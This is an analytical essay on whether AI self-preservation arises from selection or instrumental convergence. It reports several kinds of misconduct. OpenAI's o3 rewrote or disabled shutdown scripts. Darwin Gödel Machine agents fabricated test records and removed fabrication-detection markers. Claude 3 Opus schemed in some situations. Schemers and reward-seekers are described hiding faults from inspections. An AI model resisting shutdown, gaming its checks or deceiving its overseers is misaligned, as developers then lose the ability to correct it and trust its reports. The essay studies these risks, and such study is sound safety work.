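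If selection can favor self-sacrifice, Hendrycks has a weaker case for replacing instrumental convergence with fitness convergence. Fitness convergence would then predict that an AI will resist shutdown only where resisting spreads more of its information than giving way. Instrumental convergence has a similar exception, since an agent with a good enough successor has little reason to stay on. In both accounts, an individual's survival matters only if it helps to spread information (Hendrycks) or achieve a goal (Bostrom).

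Boudry prefers selection because, as he writes in Quillette, it is a "proven mechanism" for producing selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on "contested assumptions" about how thinking and motivation are connected. He goes further in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, arguing that we shouldn't expect AI to develop instincts for self-preservation unless we let it evolve through blind natural selection. On this view, the two explanations compete. His earlier, more cautious paper with Friederich mentions instrumental convergence as a separate line of argument and leaves it out of scope.

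Natural selection has produced animals that fight for their lives, but this doesn't prove that it is doing the same to AI, and Boudry thinks it isn't. If an AI agent blocked its own shutdown, we would learn little about the cause from how fear evolved in foxes. Boudry's claim is also about instincts, and an agent can protect itself without one, as people do when they buy smoke alarms because they have thought about fires. Boudry could reply that those people already want to live, and that evolution gave them this wish. But Omohundro's chess robot needs only a lasting goal about chess to have a reason to protect itself, so the disagreement is about whether a machine would come to have such a goal without blind selection.

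### Ultimate and proximate causes

Biologists have a standard way to tell whether two explanations of a behavior are rivals. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr proposed it in 1961, using bird migration as an example, according to Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* Mayr used "proximate cause" for how a bird's brain finds the way and "ultimate cause" for how the birds evolved to make such long journeys. *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo* (Brown, 2020) describes proximate causes as the immediate mechanisms at work in an individual and places ultimate causes in the history of its population. Mayr held that the two answer different questions and are not alternatives, according to Laland, Sterelny and colleagues in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*.

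Selection and instrumental convergence could both explain the same act of self-preservation, because selection offers an ultimate cause and instrumental convergence offers a proximate one. Suppose an AI agent deletes a script that was about to shut it down. The proximate cause is what happened in the network at that moment. The agent may have planned ahead and treated the script as an obstacle to its task, as instrumental convergence suggests, but it may also have followed a habit or imitated a robot in a story. The ultimate cause is the process that produced a network that behaves this way. Perhaps earlier versions that got past obstacles scored higher, and training strengthened the tendency.

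However, selection need not have favored self-preservation itself. Hearts evolved because they pump blood, and their thumping sound is a by-product. Similarly, a developer might keep the models that are best at finishing long projects and never threaten to shut them down. One of these models could still resist the first time somebody tries, because it plans well and can predict that a shutdown would leave its project unfinished. Selection would explain why the model plans, and instrumental reasoning would explain why planning leads to resistance. In Hendrycks's example of an AI that lasts because it is hard to deactivate, by contrast, the resistance itself gives the system its advantage.

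Laland and colleagues ask whether Mayr's distinction is still useful, and AI gives a particular reason to be careful with it. Unlike a migrating bird, which knows nothing about natural selection, an AI model may reason about how its developers score, test and choose models, and may behave differently as a result. That reasoning then affects which models the developers keep, so the proximate cause of the model's behavior becomes part of the ultimate cause.

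Hendrycks's main text combines the two explanations, so the table in his appendix exaggerates his break with earlier work. In his fictional story about companies that adopt AI agents, many agents begin to preserve themselves "since their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function." This is Omohundro's argument, and Hendrycks cites him again when arguing that self-preserving systems are more likely to propagate. He also combines the two explanations when he discusses power-seeking. An agent with more resources is better at accomplishing its creator's goals, which leads more people to adopt it.

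*The convergent dynamic we missed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also presents the two as complements that operate side by side. It attributes instrumental convergence to optimization inside a machine, which works toward explicit goals. It adds "substrate-needs convergence", in which selection from outside favors components that meet implicit needs. Other writers link the two more closely by treating instrumental reasoning as the trait that selection strengthens.

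### Christiano's influence-seeking policies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an early version of this combined account, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. It starts from patterns that tend to expand their own influence, meaning their control over what happens. Examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists, it can come to dominate a large system unless competition or a deliberate effort stops it.

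Training tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation will score well, because a policy has to score well to be deployed. Instrumental reasoning explains why the policy scores well, and selection explains why training keeps it. The policy's final goal hardly matters, because influence would be useful both for proving theorems and for filling the world with paperclips.

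Christiano didn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. One reason for worry was that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. A reason for reassurance was that training changes a policy in small steps, so it might produce roughly the right behavior before the policy is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. But if a policy became that sophisticated with a slightly wrong idea of the intended goal, making it seek influence a little more would improve its score just as well as correcting the idea. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

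The worry about the narrow target relies on counting possible goals, so Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems applies to it too. Christiano's point about small modifications is more informative because it concerns the path training takes, though he had no measurements of it.

Christiano was also pessimistic about removing influence-seekers once they existed. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Any check depends on the checker understanding something that the influence-seeker doesn't. He expected most such systems to be useful and look harmless at first, but imagined that an automated law enforcement system might one day defend itself when people noticed its bad behavior and tried to decommission it.

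The argument applies whether the patterns sit in one computer or are spread across an economy, and whether an algorithm adjusts a network or engineers adjust an automated company. It therefore covers both Hendrycks's competing firms and a single training run. Because it is so general, it gives little help in predicting which motives a given kind of training will produce.

### The behavioral selection model

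Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make such predictions possible in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They say it mostly repackages existing ideas, but it is the most developed version of the combined view.

The model concerns "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. A pattern has more influence the more the AI's actions would change without it. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for nearby trash. If reinforcement learning rewards this behavior, it strengthens the circuits responsible, and the pattern gains influence. Mallen and Shlegeris expect AIs to end up with patterns whose behavior increases their own influence. In Lewontin's terms, the population is a set of patterns within one network, and a pattern's fitness is its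 influence on the AI that people eventually use.

A motivation, in their sense, is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. Describing a network as having a motivation is a way to predict its outputs from its inputs, whether or not it contains anything like a human desire.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects to work out which motivations training will strengthen. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high rating from a reward model, a separate program that scores its work. Arrows lead from the agent's actions to the test results and the rating, from those to reward, and from reward to influence in deployment, when people put the model to use. More arrows lead from that influence to its consequences, such as long-term power and more paperclips. They assess a motivation by finding its aim on the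 graph and asking whether an agent that pursued it would also gain influence in deployment.

Suppose a coding task has ten tests worth one point each, one of which mistakenly accepts only a wrong answer, and a rating worth up to 5 points. A model that tries only to write correct code passes nine tests and gets a rating of 4, for a total of 13. Another model adds a special case to pass the faulty test, polishes its code to please the rater, and gets all 15 points. Training strengthens whatever led to the 15, even if the developers wanted the first model's honest approach.

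Several very different motivations could lead to that score. Fitness-seekers aim for reward, influence in deployment, or a close stand-in for either. A reward-seeker passes the faulty test because it wants the point, while an influence-seeker passes it because patterns that earn points tend to remain in the model. The two would behave differently if developers honestly offered a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the behavior away, and the influence-seeker would decline because accepting would expose it.

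A schemer's goal lies beyond deployment on the graph. A schemer that wants paperclips, for example, passes the faulty test because it has to be deployed before it can make any. Its self-preservation comes from the instrumental reasoning Bostrom described, and training reinforces this reasoning every time it leads to a high score. The two explanations fit together best here, because instrumental convergence explains why the schemer tries to preserve itself and selection explains why the reasoning is still there when training ends.

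A model could also get 15 through a mixture of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a "kludge". One motive might be to pass every test, right or wrong, and another to please the rater. Neither motive has to concern the future. Such a model might not protect itself at all, or it might override a shutdown only because the shutdown would interrupt a test.

Whether a motive spreads can also depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose a model's motive is to get a high number in the file where the developers record its reward. If it can edit the file, it can raise the number without earning any reward, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and training does strengthen the motive.

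Instrumental reasoning can even lower fitness. A schemer that wants paperclips might see a better way to get them than being deployed, such as copying its weights to another computer, making a deal with its developers or deliberately doing poor safety research. It could lose influence if the developers found out about any of these. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and reveal itself. Selection would then work against the schemer for pursuing its long-term goal too eagerly.

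### Which motives would win

The graph can't determine which of these motives a model will have, because all of them can earn the highest score. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add implicit priors, their term for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. They compare the result to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the new evidence and what seemed likely beforehand.

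The number of possible long-term goals favors schemers, since nearly all of them would give a model a reason to seek influence. But a commenter objected that such counting is invalid unless one also considers which goals neural networks tend to learn. Speed favors fitness-seekers, since a model that wants reward for its own sake can skip reasoning about how reward would serve a long-term goal. Narrow motives may be faster still, but they are less useful on unfamiliar tasks. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses simple models to show why varied training might favor general motives such as reward-seeking, if learning in one environment carries over to others.

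According to Mallen and Shlegeris, pretraining also matters because current models often stay close to the behavior they learned from human text. Many finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have raised their reward, so training can't strengthen those tricks. Mallen and Shlegeris expect fitness to be an important influence on AI motives but not the only one.

An instrumental goal may also become a final goal during training. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen points out that a schemer needs extra computation to keep track of why it wants to do well and to notice when another strategy would serve its goal better. If that computation never affects its behavior in training, it may atrophy, leaving a model that wants reward or influence for its own sake. Similarly, a hungry animal eats without calculating how food will help it leave descendants. This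 change in the model's goals is close to the flaw Hendrycks called fragile, in which an AI comes to value a means as an end. Here there is a reason to expect it, because training doesn't favor the longer reasoning if the shorter version earns the same reward.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, praised the model but objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. An AI that thinks about its own goals might revise them in ways that its reward history wouldn't predict. Mallen agreed in a later clarification and added that reflection might be the dominant cause of such AIs' motives. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than directly from what helped our ancestors reproduce, and Mallen expects something similar once AIs can share memories and work coherently for long periods. The model would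 then be most useful in the short and medium term.

In the Redwood Research post, Mallen gives two reasons to doubt that fitness-seeking would survive reflection. An AI that wants reward on the current task has little reason to preserve that desire, so even a weak long-term goal might displace it. The idea of reward also becomes hard to apply if the AI could control the process that assigns rewards. If this is right, training could produce a reward-seeker that later turns into something like a schemer. Selection would explain its initial motives, but its self-preservation would depend on its own reasoning, much as Omohundro expected.

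### The charge of circularity

A schemer avoids correction by behaving well as long as its developers can punish it. Boudry and Friederich consider this kind of deception nearly circular as an explanation of selfishness, because an AI would already have to be selfish to attempt it.

The objection works against an account that relies on selection alone. But a scheming AI can start with a goal unrelated to survival, such as making paperclips, and conclude that it has to deceive people to achieve it. By Boudry and Friederich's own definition, such an AI isn't selfish, because its continued existence is not among its unconditional goals. Instrumental convergence explains the motive for deception without assuming selfishness, but their paper sets that argument aside.

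Training may also provide something like the many generations that Boudry and Friederich think selfishness would need to build up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pattern leading to scheming starts with 1 percent of the influence over a model's behavior, and that each update in a training run raises its influence relative to the honest patterns by 1 percent. Its share would reach about 59 percent after 500 updates and more than 99 percent after 1,000. Developers who looked only at the scores would see the model improving. This example assumes that the scheming pattern always earns more reward than the honest ones and that no other motive earns as much. Boudry and Friederich could reply that the updates take place within one system, so they aren't generations in their sense.

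The combined account still has to explain where the goal comes from. In the comments on the behavioral selection model, a reader suggested that an AI with good values might protect them by never trying the tricks that training would reward. Mallen replied that this works only if those values already control the AI's behavior, and asked how they could have gained control without first earning reward. The same question applies to a goal about paperclips. A weak long-term goal gives a model no reason to scheme if the model doesn't yet understand its training, so selection doesn't favor the goal. Selection can spread the goal once it becomes useful, as it can spread a helpful mutation, but doesn't explain how the goal first arose. The charge of circularity therefore fails against the combined account, but Boudry's doubt about whether machines will have lasting goals still applies.

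### Where they still disagree

The two explanations make different claims about what an AI would preserve. Suppose a model's final goal is to protect forests, and its developer plans to retrain it to sell furniture. The new version will have ten times as many customers and keep nearly all of the old one's knowledge and habits. Retraining would therefore spread most of the model's information more widely, and selection among models favors those that are easy to retrain in this way. But the new version would no longer protect forests, so by instrumental convergence the original model has a reason to resist. If the developer instead planned to replace it with a completely different model that also protected forests, the original could accept the replacement even though none of its weights would remain.

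A fitness-seeker may have a much narrower interest. In the Redwood Research post, Mallen describes an AI that cares only about the return on its current action, which reinforcement learning defines as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is again the discount factor. Such an AI has no reason to care about the return on its next action, let alone whether its weights survive. A more common kind of reward-seeker would care about the whole current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. If developers used one copy of it to monitor another, the monitor would probably report any misbehavior it could prove, because reporting would earn reward and the other copy's success would not. But two copies of a schemer that share a long-term goal would have a reason to protect each other.

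The explanations also differ over whether self-preservation can arise in a single system. Hendrycks's argument requires many competing AIs, while Bostrom's applies even to one without rivals. The behavioral selection model lies between them because it involves competition, but that competition can occur among patterns inside a single AI during training. It ends when training stops and the weights no longer change, but a schemer it produced can still reason about how to survive. An agreement to slow the race between companies would therefore reduce the pressure Hendrycks describes without making an existing schemer safer.

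Finally, the explanations differ on intent. Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense doesn't require it, while instrumental convergence requires a system that can in some way connect being shut down with failing to reach its goal. Mallen and Shlegeris ask only whether treating the system as if it had a motive helps predict what it will do. A payroll program that a company can't do without modestly supports Hendrycks's theory, but it is no evidence for Bostrom's, because nothing in the program represents the possibility of being switched off.

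## What each explanation predicts for current training methods

Developers train current AI models in several stages, and the two explanations of self-preservation differ on which stages should produce it. If selection is the cause, self-preservation should grow wherever staying on earns a system a better score than accepting interruption. If instrumental convergence is the cause, it should appear once a model has a goal that shutdown would leave unfinished, whatever the scoring rule. Nearly every stage relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, so the argument from selection depends partly on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

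### Gradient descent and natural selection

Gradient descent works on one network at a time. After scoring some of the network's output, the training program calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have scored better, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. The rule for a single weight, θ, is

Δθ = η × slope

where the slope is how fast the score rises as θ increases, and η, the learning rate, is a number that engineers choose.

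The covariance term of the Price equation has the same form. If average fitness is 1, then

Cov(w, z) = Var(z) × slope

where the slope is how fast fitness rises with the trait z. In the earlier example, one agent in five was hard to switch off, and people copied such agents 1.2 times as often as the rest. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the slope is 0.2 / 1.04, or about 0.19. Their product is 0.031, the same rise in one generation as before. Variance among the members of a population therefore does the job that the learning rate does in training.

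Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is usually the slope of performance, and M rescales it, as the variance and the learning rate do above. The bias b covers influences such as momentum, which carries earlier steps forward. The term ξ is random noise. Frank presents the formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it fits a process that rewards obedience just as well as one that rewards resistance.

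Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, proves a stricter equivalence. Ordinary gradient descent and several of its relatives become faithful simulations of an evolving asexual population if engineers add the right amount of noise at each step. To a close approximation, the variance of that noise is

W = μ² − (V′ − V)

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation, and V and V′ are the variances of the tracked group before and after the step. If the group's variance stays the same, the noise equals the mutation. If it shrinks, the lost variation has to reappear as random movement. The widely used optimizer Adam needs a change to its momentum term before it qualifies. Engineers don't normally add noise by this rule, so an ordinary training run resembles evolution without being one of Grimmer's simulations.

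Gradient descent resembles natural selection in how an average moves, but not in which individuals survive. Selection can act only on variants that already exist, and the less successful ones leave fewer copies. Gradient descent calculates from one network how slightly different networks would have scored, without building them. It then overwrites the old weights, so the old and new networks never compete. Training by itself therefore gives a whole network no advantage for avoiding deletion, although it can strengthen a habit within the network that helps it avoid deletion.

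Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler is right about gradient descent, but developers also choose among finished models, copying some and dropping others.

Persistence plays one small part in training. In simulated evolution with a high mutation rate, designs that tolerate mutation outcompete fitter designs that break easily, an effect known as "survival of the flattest". Grimmer describes work by Kucharavy and colleagues in 2023 that compares this to "flat minima", settings of a network's weights where small changes barely affect performance. A behavior stored in such a setting would be harder to lose by accident, but this is unrelated to whether a model resists being switched off.

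### Pretraining and preference tuning

In pretraining, the network's guesses about the next token vary. The training program keeps changes to the weights that make the real next token more likely, so which changes it keeps depends on human text. Staying switched on can't raise the network's score, because the network takes no actions and its predictions can't prolong the training run.

Selection therefore predicts that a pretrained network will produce text about survival wherever people write about it, but that pretraining won't reward resistance to shutdown. Instrumental convergence also predicts no resistance from the network itself, because its training score doesn't depend on anything after the next token. But a network that can continue any story can also continue one in which a robot reasons that it must disable its off switch to fetch the coffee. A model that merely imitated a fear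 of death would support neither explanation, but imitated reasoning is harder to classify, because a model that learned to plan from human examples is still planning.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation to have less influence as developers use more reinforcement learning, so the training stages after imitation should matter more in later models than in earlier ones.

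In preference tuning, people compare different answers to the same request, and training adjusts the network to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Often a reward model trained on such comparisons scores the answers instead. Raters normally judge a finished answer, so running for longer does not in itself raise the model's score. A plea to be kept running would raise the score only if raters found it appealing.

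The selection explanation predicts that current training methods will produce deferential, flattering models. In Boudry's essay, the writer David Pinsof attributes the character of AI systems to incentives "designed to satisfy technophobic humans" rather than to a history of violent competition. Instrumental convergence also predicts little resistance as long as the model's goal doesn't extend beyond its answer. Preference tuning could still make resistance more likely if raters favored answers that express lasting commitments, since a model that acquired such a commitment would have a reason to protect it.

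### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

A model that spends hours repairing a program has much more work to lose to an interruption than one that answers a single question. Developers train the model by having it attempt such tasks many times, and its actions vary between attempts. Tests or a reward model score each result, and training strengthens whatever in the network produced the better attempts. Developers of language models normally give a single reward at the end of an attempt, or episode, according to Redwood Research's January 2026 post on fitness-seekers. Every action in the episode then shares the credit, including any that prevented a shutdown.

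Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a coding task. Whenever it gets to the end, it solves the task and earns 1 point. In 200 attempts, a script that will shut the model down appears halfway through. The model leaves the script alone 190 times and, more or less by chance, deletes it 10 times.

If an interrupted attempt earns nothing, the 800 undisturbed attempts and the 10 with deletions earn 1 point each, and the 190 in which the model left the script alone earn 0, for an average of 0.81. A common form of reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if their attempt beat the average and less likely if it fell short. The attempts with deletions beat the average by 0.19, and the 190 fell short by 0.81. Both results make the model more likely to delete the script next time. A habit of removing files of that kind would be enough, even if the model had no idea what a shutdown is.

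Suppose the developers discard all 200 attempts in which the script appeared. The remaining 800 contain no decision about the script, so training on them does not directly push the model toward either choice.

Developers have to discard the 10 deletions as well as the 190 interrupted attempts. With the averaging method, keeping the 10 would do no harm in this example, because all 810 remaining attempts would earn the same point. But developers also train models to imitate successful attempts. In that case, the data would show no response to the script except deleting it, and the new model would learn to treat deletion as normal. Discarding only the attempts that ended early can therefore teach resistance, even though the rule looks neutral.

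They could also reward compliance by giving the full point to an attempt that accepts the shutdown and nothing to one that deletes the script. This is close to Boudry's proposal. The average score is then 0.99, so a deletion scores 0.99 below average and training pushes strongly against it.

Instrumental reasoning could lead to resistance under all three rules once the model has a goal that outlasts the episode. Suppose the model wants a program to stay in use for years. If it expects to protect the program after release, a permanent shutdown threatens that goal however the developers scored the 200 attempts. Discarding those attempts removes the direct pressure toward resistance, but also a chance to train against it. The other 800 attempts may still make the model better at getting past obstacles. If the developers reward compliance instead, the model has a reason to comply during training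 and to resist later, when nobody is scoring it.

If a model that cares only about reward receives it after building a single practice task, the model has little time to secure its own survival and little reason to do so afterwards. It has more time and more reason in an episode that lasts for months. An episode covers all the actions that share a reward, which may come from several separate transcripts, and Redwood Research points out that a model might come to treat its whole deployment as one episode.

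Developers could test the two explanations by training copies of one model under different rules. If only the copy that earned nothing for interrupted attempts later resisted shutdown, reinforcement would be the best explanation. If a copy resisted just as much after developers had discarded every training attempt that involved a shutdown script, direct reinforcement couldn't be the cause. The cause might then be instrumental reasoning, but it might also be imitation or a habit of clearing obstacles learned on other tasks.

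### Safety training and the choice among versions

In safety training, developers put a model in situations where it might do harm and reward it for refusing, admitting mistakes or accepting correction. The model's responses vary, developers use rules to judge which to approve, and training keeps whatever produced the approved ones. Resisting shutdown lowers the score whenever the graders notice it. Natural selection therefore predicts that models will comply in situations that resemble those used in training. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with a lasting goal will comply when it expects people to catch it resisting, and resist when it doesn't.

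Rewards on ordinary tasks can favor the behavior that developers are trying to remove. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a double bind in which a model with undesirable motives may need to cheat to earn a high reward but will fail inspection if it does. This should help developers. But if they keep finding the same fault and training against it, the model may learn to behave well only during inspections. Mallen and Shlegeris think that this kind of training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat better at recognizing tests.

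One such inspection uses an honest offer of reward, as in the earlier comparison of reward-seekers and influence-seekers. In Redwood Research's version, developers give a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. If developers then train against that response, a reward-seeker may learn to distrust such offers, or training may favor a motive that the test can't reveal. A company in a race must then release a model with visible faults, train against the warning signs, or fall behind.

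Influence-seeking is one motive that might escape the test. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, Mallen describes an AI that wants, as an end in itself, to be the one doing the work in deployment. It cares whether its present patterns of thought continue to be used, and might hide the misbehavior of other running copies if exposure could lead developers to withdraw or retrain the model. This is the clearest case in which selection could make something like survival a final goal. It also requires a model that understands how developers make decisions, which the blind habit of deleting a script does not.

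Scoring each step of the work instead of the outcome weakens the reward for motives aimed at outcomes, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a schemer, which seeks deployment and will earn approval for its steps if deployment requires it. Developers could instead try to select models by their internal computations, which would partly answer Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's worry that people judge AI only by its outward behavior. A model has less control over how its computations look than over what it does, but Mallen and Shlegeris warn that methods for selecting this way may still be too unreliable to shape motives much.

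When training ends, developers compare candidate models and decide which to release. Whole systems vary at this stage, and the results of tests held back from training help to decide among them. The chosen weights then run in thousands of copies, while the company shelves the others or trains them further. This is the closest that ordinary development comes to natural selection, or to breeding in Boudry and Friederich's terms. (Customers make a further choice among the models that companies release.)

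Under current training methods, a model can't improve its chances of being selected by openly fighting its operators. It has to pass the tests, so selection favors the traits testers want and any others they fail to notice. A schemer would also try to pass, to serve its own goals. Both explanations therefore predict good behavior before release, and a clean test record isn't evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ after release, when a reward-seeker may keep acting as if it were still in training, since it can't rule that out, while a schemer will look for opportunities that training never offered.

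### Automated search over agent designs

Developers can also let software search for better agents. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. In practice, a program can almost never find such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test and kept a growing archive of the resulting agents.

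Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and code that gives it tools and a way of working. The search starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent examines records of its performance on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The child then attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set. The system adds every child that runs and can still edit code to the archive. An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

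After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One agent learned to view a file by line instead of all at once, and another made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The score fell at two steps in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent. A search that always built on the latest agent did worse, as did one in which the agent making the changes never improved. The new code also worked with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 percent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

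The search doesn't reward an agent for staying switched on. The archive never removes a working agent, so an agent can't lose its place by accepting a shutdown. Every run is also isolated and has a strict time limit. Each child must still be able to edit code, which favors agents that can produce offspring, but an agent can produce offspring without protecting itself. Selection therefore predicts agents that get higher scores by whatever means work. Instrumental convergence predicts resistance to shutdown only if the language model already has a lasting goal or the search adds one, perhaps through a memory that carries a project from one run to the next.

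*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it worked on, describes an agent that wrote a false record showing that its code had passed tests it never ran, and later took that record to be true. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such fabrications and scored the results. Some agents solved the problem, but others removed the markers the scoring program used to detect fabrications, although their instructions forbade it. One of these got a perfect score. Like Volkswagen's emissions software, it passed the test without solving the problem, because the search selected agents for their scores. The researchers discovered this because the archive records every change.

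Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward their ecosystem scenario, because its agents get better at improving themselves as well as at the tests. Boudry objects that people chose those tests. He compares the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria exposed to antibiotics in a dish, and he credits the comparison to Claude.

Boudry is right about the 2025 version, because people chose both the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents can't change either. But Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future versions alter the search process and having the tasks evolve along with the agents. They also warn that if the tests leave out safety, each generation could amplify faults in the one before.

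Other systems already go some way in this direction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, the recent Hyperagents and the older Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness than a test of one agent is. In all three systems, humans still control reproduction. A search would come much closer to the ecosystem scenario if agents could rewrite the rule that picks parents or obtain their own computing time. An agent that could keep itself running might then leave more descendants.

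### The predictions side by side

The table treats each explanation as if it worked alone, although a schemer would combine them.

| Stage | Does staying on raise the score? | What selection predicts | What instrumental convergence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | Talk of survival copied from human writing | No resistance from the network itself, though a character it plays may reason its way to resistance |
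| Preference tuning | Only if raters like pleas to stay on | Whatever raters reward, such as deference and flattery | Little resistance while the model's aim ends with its answer |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Yes if interrupted attempts earn nothing; no if developers discard every attempt with an interruption | Resistance under the first rule, and no direct pressure toward it under the second | Resistance under either rule, once a goal outlasts the episode |
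| Safety training | No, if graders notice the resistance | Compliance in situations like the tests, and possibly hidden faults | Compliance under observation, and resistance when it seems likely to succeed |
| Choice among versions | No, but passing the tests keeps a version in use | Traits that testers want, and traits they miss | Good behavior before release from any model that needs to be released to reach its goal |
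| Automated search | Not in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Higher scores, including through cheating | Resistance only if the language model or its added code supplies a lasting goal |

Natural selection makes the more specific predictions, because they depend on the scoring rule used in training, which developers know. Instrumental convergence can't predict much about a model until someone has established what goals it has and how long they last.

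### What training has favored so far

The evidence from current models points mainly to a drive to score well. Redwood Research reports that AIs routinely write code that works only for the known test cases, train on data reserved for testing, and play down problems in their work. Mallen thinks this behavior is still somewhat incoherent but looks increasingly like fitness-seeking. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI agents in one hacking incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

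This fits the predictions from selection, because reinforcement learning rewards scores at every step but survival only in some circumstances. But a schemer would also cheat if it needed the points to avoid losing influence. Mallen adds that an AI may do poor work on tasks that are hard to check because it never got useful feedback on them, or because it isn't trying very hard.

Some motives also appear only in certain settings. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions an experimental Anthropic model that cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation. It also says that Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes, schemed in some situations to protect animal welfare and in others to protect its commitment to harmlessness. The Claude 3 Opus example is better evidence for instrumental reasoning, and it suggests that a model can have a lasting goal in one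 setting without pursuing it everywhere.

Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several respects. Many of them want something people can easily provide, such as a high number in a training record. Copies of a reward-seeker also have little reason to protect one another. A reward-seeker can't wait years for a good opportunity, so developers will probably notice its misbehavior early, though they may not find it alarming enough to stop.

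Fitness-seekers could still contribute to a disaster, most immediately by doing bad work. An AI that tries only to satisfy its checkers may produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, which Mallen compares to a Potemkin village. Research on making AI more capable suffers less, because experiments and benchmarks quickly show whether an idea works. Fitness-seekers might also be easy to bribe, since a person or another AI could offer them the reward they want.

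An AI model's motives could also change after release. If one running copy adopted an ambitious goal, it might pass the goal to others through shared memory or messages. Mallen cites as a precedent the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, after the trait had spread through text. If goals spread this way, selection would act on the ideas themselves, and those that led copies to preserve and repeat them would spread. Selection could then favor persistence during deployment even if it hadn't during training.

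Finally, a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might take control from people to secure its reward. This is Bostrom's argument with reward as the final goal. Even a goal that takes few resources to satisfy can be dangerous if taking control is the most reliable way to achieve it. Mallen thinks these routes account for most of the risk from misaligned AIs that aren't schemers, though he describes much of the analysis as speculative.

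Mallen suggests that developers could promise a fitness-seeker most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. In the earlier inequality, p × (V − S) > c, a reward for accepting shutdown raises S, the value the agent expects if it is off, which weakens its reason to resist. This works only if the agent believes the promise, and Mallen doubts that developers could lie about rewards for long without advanced AIs finding out.

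He also expects fitness-seekers to adapt quickly to a new scoring rule, after a few examples or perhaps just a description in the prompt. A model that resists shutdown because an interruption lowers its score should therefore stop resisting once it believes that accepting shutdown earns full marks. A model protecting a long-term goal would have reason to comply only where it expected someone to check.

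## What tests of shutdown resistance show about its cause

In most tests of shutdown resistance, a model faces being switched off while it still has work to do. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an independent lab, asked models to solve a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs. Claude and Gemini models almost always followed the shutdown procedure.

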